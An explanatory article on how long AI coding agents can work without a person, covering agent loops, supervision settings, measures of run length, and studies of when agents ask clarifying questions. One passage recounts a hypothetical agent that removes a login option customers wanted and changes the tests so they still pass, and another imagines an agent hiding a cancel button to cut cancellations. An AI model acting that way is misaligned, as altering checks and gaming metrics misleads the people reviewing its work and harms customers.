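# Task sequencing and the limits of unattended work by AI coding agents

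## What it means for a coding agent to work unattended

A coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks with little step-by-step direction. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and examines the results, continuing until a language model judges that it has met the goal a person set. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in response to text. From 2021, programmers used them mostly through assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next line or block of code for the programmer to accept or reject. Agents became established tools in 2025. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) name autonomy as the main difference between agents and earlier assistants, since a developer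 can ideally hand an agent an entire task and receive a finished change to review.

When an agent is given a whole task, the question is how long it can work before a person has to step in. Published answers range from under a minute to several weeks, largely because they measure different things.

### The loop, the turn and the pull request

A language model by itself can only produce text. The harness, the software around the model, acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes this process. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder, rules about when to ask for permission, and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds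 the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent told to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The user doesn't specify any of these steps, and each depends on the result of the previous one.

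*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) applies a four-part definition to six coding agents, chosen for their differences, and finds all four parts in each: the loop, the tools, context management, and control. Context is the text available to the model, and every model has a maximum amount it can handle. When a long job approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Control covers the rules about what the agent may do without asking.

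A turn is everything the agent does between one human message and the next. It can contain hundreds of tool calls, and it always ends with a message to the user, which may announce a result or ask a question. The agent then waits. The end of a turn therefore shows only that the model stopped requesting tools, which can happen with the task half done. A session is a series of turns that share one history. A new session starts without that history, except for whatever the agent or the user has saved in files.

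The next message can come from a program instead of a person. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a short script, known among programmers as the Ralph loop, that picks an unfinished task from a list, calls an agent, runs the tests, records what happened and starts over. A program that hands out work like this is called an orchestrator. It can keep work going through many turns and sessions while everyone is asleep.

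Agents commonly deliver their work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main copy of a project. GitHub's *About pull requests* says that a pull request brings together the changed lines, the discussion about them, and the results of automatic checks such as tests. A team can require both the checks and a human review before anyone merges the change. Until the merge, the agent's work stays separate from the software that customers use.

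### Forms of supervision

Approving each action takes the most attention. Claude Code's manual mode pauses for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network use. The strictest of the common Codex settings that OpenAI describes pauses before any command outside a trusted set. A job of a hundred actions can pause dozens of times, so the person cannot really leave.

A user can also let the agent work while watching the screen, and interrupt when necessary. In Claude Code, pressing one key stops the work immediately. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish. Watching still takes up the user's time, though the agent no longer waits for them.

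Approving a plan requires a person's attention at the start of the task. The agent explores the code and writes a proposal while the harness blocks edits to the source files. The person accepts the plan, changes it or sends it back, and may then walk away. This works well for questions that someone can foresee. Reviewing the result requires attention at the end, when a developer reads the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

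With no supervision, nobody looks at the plan, the steps or the result before the software goes into use. A team can set Codex never to stop for approval and still read every pull request. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes an arrangement that is close to unsupervised, in which an orchestrator takes jobs from a company's list of open issues, hands them to agents, checks and retries their work, and calls a person only for exceptions.

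An unattended run is a stretch of work in which no person approves, corrects or answers the agent, even if a person reviews the work afterwards or an automated reviewer checks it along the way. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode a second model examines most actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. The run is still unattended until the harness goes back to asking the user, which happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

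These settings mostly control which commands the agent may run. An agent with every permission can still reach a point where the user's request doesn't specify what the software should do. According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. When the model doesn't ask, it picks an answer itself.

Rankings of machine autonomy help distinguish an agent's need for permission from its need to know what the user prefers. Such rankings date back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) ranks AI agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant supplies expertise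 and preferences while the agent leads, an approver authorizes actions in risky situations, and an observer has only a log and an emergency switch. Much of the recent effort to let agents run longer has gone into reducing the approver's work, but a company that no longer needs anyone to approve commands may still need someone to supply expertise and preferences.

### Four lengths of one job

Suppose a company that sells invoicing software wants to let its customers export their invoices. On Monday a developer describes the feature to an agent in one message. The agent works for 28 minutes, makes 120 tool calls and opens a pull request. The developer reads it on Thursday and replies that accountants cannot do much with PDF files and need a spreadsheet as well. The agent works for another 12 minutes and makes 40 more tool calls. A colleague reviews the change the following Tuesday, and the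 company releases it on Wednesday. A contractor new to the code would have needed about seven hours to do the same job by hand.

| Length | What it counts | The invoice export |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | Clock time the agent works without human input | 28 minutes, then 12 |
| Actions per human message | Tool calls that one message sets off | 80 on average |
| Human time | Working time a person would need for the same task | 7 hours |
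| Calendar length | Time from first request to release | 9 days |

All four figures are correct, and each can change independently of the others. A faster model might halve the run time without changing the seven hours. A slow set of tests could add an hour to the run without making the job any harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found a median turn of about 45 seconds, makes a similar point that better models and several agents working at once both shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them. The study measures a turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, whether or not the user is watching.

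Human time causes the most confusion. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to measure its "time horizon". METR (2026) notes that this is not how long an AI can work independently. A report that an agent "did a seven-hour task" could refer to the 28 minutes and 12 minutes above.

The calendar time a job takes depends heavily on people and on things that break. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes launching about 1,000 agent runs to evaluate one model. The runs should in theory take around a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and several people have to check suspicious results.

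The phrase "long-running agent" is also ambiguous. Osmani finds at least three meanings in use: an agent that can reason through many dependent steps, a process that stays on for hours or days, and an assistant that keeps its memory from one task to the next. An agent that checks a mailbox every hour for a month fits the second meaning but may never do anything difficult. Osmani suggests that teams track, among other measures, the longest successful unattended run whose work somebody accepted. The acceptance condition matters because an agent that repeats steps without making progress also accumulates run time.

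### Ten steps and four product decisions

Written out as steps, the invoice export looks roughly like this:

1. Find where the existing code stores and displays invoices.
2. Choose the file formats: PDF, a spreadsheet, or a format that accounting programs can import. *Product decision.*
3. Settle who may export: the account owner, every employee with a login, or also an outside accountant. *Product decision.*
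4. Settle whether the file includes deleted invoices. *Product decision.*
5. Write the database query that collects the invoices.
6. Write the code that turns them into a file.
7. Settle what happens when a customer has 100,000 rows. *Product decision.*
8. Add the export button to the page.
9. Write tests and run them.
10. Open a pull request.

A product decision is about what the software should do, whom it is for, or what counts as finished. The other steps call for execution decisions about how to build something already settled, such as which files to change or how to phrase the query. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly divides decisions into planning and execution, though its planning category also includes the choice of technical approach. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), Morris, of the consultancy Thoughtworks,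 describes a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, and a "how loop", in which the software is built.

Deleted invoices show the difference between deciding what a program should do and executing that decision. A business facing a tax inspection may need them in the file. Another customer may have deleted an invoice because it went to the wrong person, and would be alarmed to see it again. The program runs under either rule, and an agent that picks one will probably write tests that agree with its choice. Tests can, however, expose an execution error such as a faulty database query. Decisions and execution sometimes overlap. For example, the order of the columns may seem to be purely a matter of execution, but a customer's accounting program can't read the file if the order is wrong.

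Product decisions also determine which task comes next. The problem with 100,000 rows may appear only after step 6, when someone tries the export on a very large account and the web page times out. The company could limit each export to one year, which would require a date selector. Or it could prepare the file in the background and email a link, which would require a background process, temporary storage, the text of the email and another product decision about how long the link should work. A plan approved on Monday morning would probably not have included any of these tasks or decisions.

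At each such point the agent can end its turn with a question, or it can pick an answer and carry on, perhaps noting the assumption in the pull request. In the invented case it picked PDF. That guess added 12 minutes of run time and a second round of review, and nobody noticed the mistake from Monday to Thursday. Answering a question would have taken the developer a minute on Monday, if the developer was still at the desk to see it. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an online essay by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, points out that the code often holds no trace of product decisions people made in meetings, so the agent has to assume something, and that an agent that asked about everything would never get anything done.

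The argument for keeping a person available has three premises. First, much of software work consists of tasks joined by product decisions. Second, those decisions need something that agents lack, whether that is knowledge of the customers, a memory of what colleagues agreed, or the authority to commit the company. Third, a wrong guess does more harm than stopping to ask. If all three hold, an unattended run should end at the next product decision, however well the agent handles the tasks in between. If product decisions are rare, the rule still applies but seldom ends a run. If agents can make these decisions well, or if people can easily undo a bad one, the rule is no longer justified.

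## How much of software work is deciding what to do next

The premise that software work consists largely of tasks joined by product decisions is hard to test, because people disagree about which choices are product decisions and which are execution decisions. A workable rule is to ask who would have reason to object if the choice had gone the other way. It is a product decision if a customer or the company that pays for the software would, and an execution decision if only the programmers who maintain the code would. The price of a subscription is a product decision and the name of a variable is an execution decision, but many everyday choices are harder to classify.

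### Choices near the line

A photo-sharing program might make each new album either public or private by default. The difference in the code is a single word, which an agent could fill in without pausing. But many users never open the settings page, so the default determines who sees their pictures, which makes it a product decision. The number of times the program retries a failed connection is also a default, but hardly anyone outside the team would care whether it is three or five.

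A programmer who treats an error message as a matter of wording can also make a decision about privacy without noticing. When someone fails to log in, the program can report that no account exists for that address, or only that the address or password is wrong. The more specific message helps a customer who has mistyped, but it also lets a stranger find out who has an account, which would matter a good deal on a site for people with a particular illness.

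Trading speed against cost involves both kinds of decision. An online shop can show stock levels that are an hour old, or pay for more servers and show levels that are seconds old. Working out what each option costs is technical work, while choosing between them means deciding how much fresher figures are worth to the business. But if the owner has already set a budget and a maximum delay, finding a design that meets both is a matter of execution.

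People can therefore make a product decision once, in advance, and write it down as a rule. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that software engineers increasingly produce prompts, workflow rules and decision procedures that steer a system but need a person or a model to interpret them. One of its examples is a team preparing a software release, which may write rules for when a person must intervene and who signs off. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, but it points to a difficulty in counting decisions, since one written rule can replace hundreds of separate choices. Somebody also has to write the rule and keep it up to date.

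Database layouts are probably the hardest case. A clinic's booking system might store exactly one doctor with each appointment. This looks like an execution decision because patients and receptionists can't see it, but it limits what the product can do. If the clinic later wants to book a surgeon and an anaesthetist together, a programmer has to change every part of the system that reads an appointment. Whether the original choice was a product decision depends on what the clinic was likely to want later, and the programmer may not have known to ask.

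Teams rarely discuss defaults, error messages or database layouts at length, so counting only the choices they discussed will miss many product decisions.

### Who decides in Claude Code sessions

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. All the sessions were interactive, meaning that a person and the agent took turns. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified them as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write and in what language, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

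These percentages show who made each kind of decision, not how many decisions of each kind there were. If planning decisions are a share *p* of all decisions, users make roughly 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) of the total, or 0.2 + 0.5*p*. That is about 25% if planning accounts for a tenth of all decisions and about 45% if it accounts for half. Both cases fit the published figures. The premise is about the size of *p*, and the main text of the study gives no value for it.

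The structure of the sessions gives a rough idea of how much of the work was deciding what to do next. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. That suggests around 40 actions per session. After the opening request, the user had about three chances to redirect the work, and probably used some of them just to report an error or ask for an explanation. This count leaves out any product decisions Claude made between messages.

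Turns were longer when Claude made more of the decisions. They averaged about eight actions when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. This is consistent with human decisions breaking up the work, although users may also hand over the planning mainly on tasks that suit it. Even sixteen actions is a short stretch. Users who left nearly all the planning to Claude still soon sent another message, so many turns must end for other reasons, such as the agent finishing a small task.

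The model also assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work, according to the activity that best described its aim. Anthropic combines some of them when it gives their shares:

| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Building something new | 25% |
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Testing code; orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines | 5% |
| Operating software, such as deploying, configuring and monitoring it | 17% |
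| Understanding an existing system; planning a change | 14% |
| Analysing data; writing presentations and other documents | 13% |

The 14% includes sessions that people spent finding out how existing code works, and it omits every decision they made while building or fixing something. It therefore doesn't measure the share of work that consists of deciding what to do.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software grew from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and document writing together grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, judged by what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. A repair usually has an agreed goal, which is to make the program do what its makers intended, whereas someone has to decide what a report is for and when it is good enough. The change in the mix of work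 may therefore have increased the proportion of product decisions, though Anthropic reports no measurement of this.

Users' knowledge of the task also affected how much work Claude did in response to each message. The model rated expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. By this standard, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. A novice's message typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about twelve actions and 3,200 words.

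Experts' sessions also went better. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software job. Professional background mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

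An expert probably settles several product decisions in one message. The accountant's rules might otherwise have come up one at a time, each leading to a question or a wrong guess. If so, how often a person has to step in depends partly on how much they can specify at the outset. The evidence is indirect, because a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and precise instructions could make a session look more successful than it was.

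The 70% figure has further weaknesses as a measure of product decisions. It counts choices of technical approach as planning, so a user who tells Claude which charting library to use adds to the total even if no customer could see the difference. The labelling is also hard to check. Automatic records show code changes in over 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code, but the records can't be used to confirm who made a decision. If Claude proposes an approach and the user replies "fine", either could be credited with the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide a reliable standard.

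The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as when a script calls the agent. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. Every session in the sample had a person on hand to make decisions, so the results can't show how much planning agents do when nobody is there. The study also counts all decisions equally, so choosing the colour of a button adds as much to the total as choosing to stop storing customers' addresses.

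### How developers spend their time

A transcript begins when someone opens the tool, by which point a team may have spent days deciding what to build. Surveys of working time also cover work done outside the tool. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed, conducted in June and July 2024, before coding agents were widely used. Of the 6,000 randomly selected Microsoft developers invited in India and the United States, 484 gave complete responses. They reported how many hours they had spent on sixteen activities over the previous five working days.

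Communication and meetings took the largest share of the week, at about 12%. Coding took about 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6%, and reviewing other people's code 5%. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of their time coding and 15% designing systems. The survey covered only one company, Microsoft, had a response rate of 8%, and relied on people's own estimates. Microsoft was also running a security drive at the time, which may have displaced other work.

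Other figures for coding are similarly low. In an article introducing its EngThrive framework for measuring productivity, Microsoft estimates that developers across the industry spend roughly 15% of their day writing new code, or 25–30% including testing and debugging. The article gives no sample size. Atlassian, which sells project management software, puts coding at 16%, citing a 2025 survey.

Much of the remaining 70% or more of developers' time goes on maintenance, compliance and administration rather than deciding what to build, and people hold many meetings just to pass on news. Even on the generous assumption that the Microsoft developers in the 2024 survey devoted all their meetings, system design and code review to product decisions, those decisions would take up about 23% of the week. Counting only the part of system design that affects customers would give a few percent. Both estimates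 leave out the decisions developers make while writing code, as well as the work of product managers and designers, whose jobs consist largely of product decisions.

In a more recent survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI and how they divided their working time between activities. METR hasn't published an analysis of the answers about time, but its quality checks give a reason for caution about all such surveys. By far the most common flaw in the responses was an impossible division of time, in which a respondent's activities added up to 150% or more of the working week.

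*Research acceleration* (2026), a report OpenAI published in November, classifies its own researchers' contributions by research area and counts them in workweeks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the total for safety and alignment rose by 77% from January through September, the largest absolute increase of any area. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, transfers of existing staff, and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also cautioned that the tally is a proxy for where researchers directed their effort and doesn't cover all the time they worked. Because the tally is sorted by subject, it doesn't distinguish a week spent choosing experiments from a week spent running them.

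OpenAI's interviews with its researchers bear more directly on who makes the decisions. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. These are recollections about research ideas, and they don't show how often such choices arise in ordinary software work.

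### Measuring the choice of the next task

No published study appears to measure directly how much of software work is choosing the next task. The surveys are compatible with anything from a few percent to about a quarter of a developer's week, and decisions made during coding could push the figure higher. But for unattended work, how often these choices arise matters more than how long they take. A one-minute decision can hold up a whole night's work if nobody is awake to make it, as could have happened with the file format question in the invoice export. The Claude Code data suggest that people return to the agent about every ten actions and make most of the planning decisions when they do. Product decisions could therefore plausibly interrupt ordinary work fairly often, but the data don't establish that they come between most tasks.

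A direct study would need a broad sample of work, and Anthropic has shown one way to collect it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and other documents for July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation. The index weights tasks by the human working time they involve, according to The Rundown AI.

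Researchers could apply a similar method to finished features from a range of companies, using meeting notes and logs of unattended agents as well as interactive sessions. People who know each product would mark every point where one task ended and another began, and record why the next task followed, for example because the original request required it, a test failed, or someone chose between options that a customer or the company would have cared about. Two people would label each feature independently to show how far they agree. They would also estimate how much work reversing each decision would take, so that the clinic's database layout would count for more than the colour of a button.

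Finding decisions that nobody noticed would require a different approach. The researchers could give the same request to several developers or agents working separately, then compare the finished programs. Any difference that users could notice would reflect a product decision, whether or not the logs recorded it. For example, one login page might reveal who has an account while another does not, even though nobody had discussed it.

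Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarized by gentic.news, reports that the best available model's choice of the next step in research beat the human's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% in April 2026. Those percentages measure the quality of the choices, not how often they come up. The most useful thing a new study could measure is the typical amount of work between one product decision and the next, in the time a person would need to do it. An agent that had to stop for every product decision could seldom work alone for long if that figure were twenty minutes, but it could finish a good deal of software before it needed an answer if the figure were two days.

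## Why product decisions may need a person

The second premise of the argument for keeping a person available is that product decisions need something agents lack. An agent may lack the relevant facts, or the choice may depend on what somebody wants or require authority that only certain people have. Evidence of whether a choice was right may also arrive too late for the agent to learn from it during its run. Better models would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

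### Facts that nobody wrote down

In the invoice export, the agent chose PDF because neither the code nor the developer's message mentioned accountants. A more knowledgeable model might have guessed that accountants would want a spreadsheet, since most of them use one. But if a salesperson had also promised the company's largest customer over the phone that the customer's accounting program could import the file, the agent could not have learned about that promise from general knowledge.

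The obvious remedy is to give the agent more to read. It might find forty requests for spreadsheets in the support tickets. Usage records would show whether the biggest accounts hold enough invoices to make an export of 100,000 rows realistic. If the company transcribed its sales calls, the agent could even search for the promise.

This greatly weakens the argument, though it depends on access as well as on the model's ability. A company may have good reasons to keep customers' invoices away from an agent. Records also show only part of what people need. Someone who tried the product, found no export feature and left probably never sent a support ticket.

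Better models should find and combine scattered evidence more reliably. They should also detect missing information and request it more often, an ability researchers have tested directly.

### Experiments with incomplete requests

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each report to remove much of the detail. Agents based on six models then tried to solve the problems in three settings: with the full report, with the short report and nobody to ask, and with the short report and a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full report and a list of the files that needed changing, and was instructed to say it didn't have the information if the report didn't contain it.

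All six models did better when they could ask questions, solving up to 74% more problems than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. However, the researchers had to instruct the agents to ask questions to get these results. Without that instruction, the agents almost never asked any.

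In a second experiment, the agents received either the full or the short report and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. An agent was correct if it asked about a short report or went ahead without asking on a full one, so guessing at random would score 50%.

| Model | Correct, neutral instructions | Correct, strong encouragement | Short reports not queried, strong encouragement | Full reports queried, strong encouragement |
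|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen 3 Coder was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at solving the original problems, yet it never asked a question. Being good at programming evidently doesn't make a model check what the user meant. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, and Deepseek-v2 asked less often when the instructions encouraged questions more strongly. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns of each exchange, so the figures leave out questions about gaps that an agent discovers halfway through the work.

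The agents also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find. When the experiment required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four per problem and Qwen 3 Coder six, but they obtained almost the same amount of new information. Deepseek-v2 often asked for technical details that a user would be unlikely to know, and Llama 3.1 asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed.

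Some of the missing facts, such as which file to change, were already in the code. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 37% of problems when it got file locations from the user and 25% when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty. Still, Sonnet 4's smaller gap is what one would expect if stronger models can find such facts in the code themselves and so need a person less for them.

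In a follow-up study, *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which missing details do the most damage. They removed different kinds of information from the same set of reports and gave 700 of the incomplete versions to an agent based on ByteDance's Seed OSS 36B model. The agent solved 23.7% when it couldn't ask questions, compared with 43.8% when the reports were complete. Missing error messages appeared to hurt most, followed by missing guidance on how to make the fix and missing details of the software environment, such as version numbers. A missing description of what the program should do appeared to matter less, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish the order.

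The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before the coding agent began. Training rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. For example, a user can say which web address appears in an error message, but not the state of the program's internal cache. With CLARITI's questions, the agent solved 36.8% of the problems, about as many as with questions from OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Developers can therefore train a model to ask good questions. Asking a larger number of questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse, probably because the answers added irrelevant material.

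The description of what the program should do comes closest to a product decision among the details the researchers removed. They also examined 112 reports that experts had rated as seriously incomplete to begin with. The share lacking such a description is 33% in the paper's table but 65% in its text, so it is unclear how common the gap was.

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The larger problem with applying the results to product decisions is that somebody had already written down the missing facts, and tests defined the right answer. A manager who is asked whether an export should include deleted invoices may never have thought about it and would have to decide, which the simulated user in these experiments never had to do.

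### Choices that depend on what people want

Suppose the agent has read every ticket and knows that half the customers want deleted invoices in the file and half don't. It has all the facts, but they don't determine what to do. The company could add a setting and accept a more complicated screen, side with the customers who pay most, or include everything in case a tax inspector asks for it. The best choice depends on what the company wants its product to be.

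Product decisions come up more often as agents make programming easier. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, describes returning to old, unfinished projects that agents can now complete quickly. Someone still has to decide who each project is for and whether it should exist, especially since even five users may expect someone to maintain it.

An agent could try out its ideas on simulated customers, which are language models told to respond like an accountant or a shop owner. This costs little and may well catch a confusing label. But if the agent wrongly believes that accountants are happy with PDF files, a simulated accountant based on the same model probably will be too. The simulated user in the Ambig-SWE experiments was useful because it was given the correct answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues meant it to supply information rather than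 to imitate real people, who they warn may be less cooperative.

The agent could also guess and let people correct the result. For the colour of a button this is better than asking, and people often find it easier to say what they want once they see a finished version. Guessing works less well when nobody notices the guess. Osmani imagines asking an agent to add GitHub to the services that customers can use to log in. The page has room for only three services, so the agent removes one that customers wanted. All the tests pass because the agent has changed them too. The company might find out only when customers complain that they can't log in. Some wrong guesses also can't be undone. A photo-sharing company can make an album private again, but strangers may already have seen the pictures.

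Better models would probably predict a person's preferences more accurately, particularly with a record of that person's earlier decisions. A manager who had agreed with 95 of an agent's last 100 guesses might sensibly stop checking the guesses about minor decisions. But even an agent that perfectly predicted what each customer wants couldn't determine from that alone what to do when customers want incompatible things.

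### Authority to decide

A choice between two groups of customers may need a person because the company has given an employee the job of making it, even if that employee is no wiser than an agent. Raising a price or promising to keep records for ten years commits the company, and whoever approved the decision may have to explain it to customers, a regulator or a court. If an agent made such a decision without permission, the company would have a problem even if the choice was a good one.

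Companies can, however, delegate authority in advance, as they already do with staff. A support worker might be allowed to refund up to $50 without asking. A developer could similarly tell an agent to prefer options that expose less customer data, never to change a price, and to stop before deleting any records. In a sample set of instructions, Osmani forbids the agent to change the login system, billing, the database structure, or what existing tests check for. The agent must list any decisions a person still needs to make, and it may not merge its own work. Vercel, a web hosting company, labels some of its agents' runs "manual", meaning the agent has reached a boundary it may not yet be allowed to cross.

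Rules written in advance cover only what somebody foresaw. A rule against changing prices may not cover the length of a free trial, even though shortening the trial makes customers pay sooner. The agent also has to interpret the rule correctly. In its June evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

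Even a more capable model has only the authority that a company grants it, within legal limits. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though most ordinary software falls outside that category. A good track record would give companies a reason to delegate more.

The need for authority is nonetheless a weak reason to keep someone available throughout a run, because a manager can set limits in the evening and take responsibility for the result the next morning. Only decisions outside those limits have to wait, and the agent may be able to do other work while it waits. The practical arrangements can still go wrong. When Osmani's sample system first stopped to request information, it was right to stop, but Osmani couldn't tell where to enter the answer.

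### Feedback that comes too late

A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, reports many kinds of error within seconds. But a company may not learn whether a feature such as invoice export was worth building until customers decide whether to renew their subscriptions a year later. An agent can't correct a bad product decision during its run if the evidence arrives months afterwards.

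Slow feedback also makes it harder to train agents to choose well. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

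A company can get feedback sooner by having the agent show the new version of a product to some customers and the old version to others, then keep whichever does better. No person needs to be involved while the trial runs, and this can work very well for a large online shop testing the layout of its payment page.

Smaller companies often have too few customers to measure the effect of a product change reliably. If a fraction *p* of people normally buy something and a change alters that fraction by *d*, a common rule of thumb is that each test group needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes roughly 30,000 people per group. A firm that sells invoicing software to 2,000 businesses could not reliably detect a rise that small.

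Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Hiding the cancel button would probably reduce cancellations in a month-long trial, and an agent told to reduce them might keep the change. The company could then lose far more customers over the following year as they realised it had hidden the button. Agents have had trouble with this sort of choice. METR found that Claude Mythos 5, working on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and what information to prioritise.

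Better models could design better trials and choose more sensible measures, but renewal results would still take a year, and a small firm would still have few customers to study. A product manager faces the same delay and has to rely on experience with earlier products. Late feedback therefore justifies involving a person only if that person's judgment is better than the agent's.

### METR's judgment tasks

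METR has compared models with people on work that depends on judgment, though not on product decisions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's latest round of capability tests. According to Newsroom America, the tests included longer software tasks and open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research.

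In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees didn't consider any of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements could both be true if designs can improve enough to meet METR's minimum standard and still not be useful to its staff. Newsroom America doesn't report how designs by people scored.

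In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, introduced in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). METR (2026) had included it in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the dataset, which contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1, one for overall quality and the others for specific qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central the disputed point is. A model reads the position and the critique and gives its own scores. Its error depends on how far its scores are from the human rater's, with overall quality carrying half the weight. If the person gives a critique 0.8 for overall quality and the model gives it 0.4,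 the difference adds 0.2 to the error.

Designing an evaluation resembles product work. The model has to work out what would be worth making for a particular group of people, who then judge the result, and passing a set of tests isn't enough. But METR's researchers are demanding specialists, and inventing a useful evaluation is much harder than choosing a file format, so an agent could fail at the first and still do the second well.

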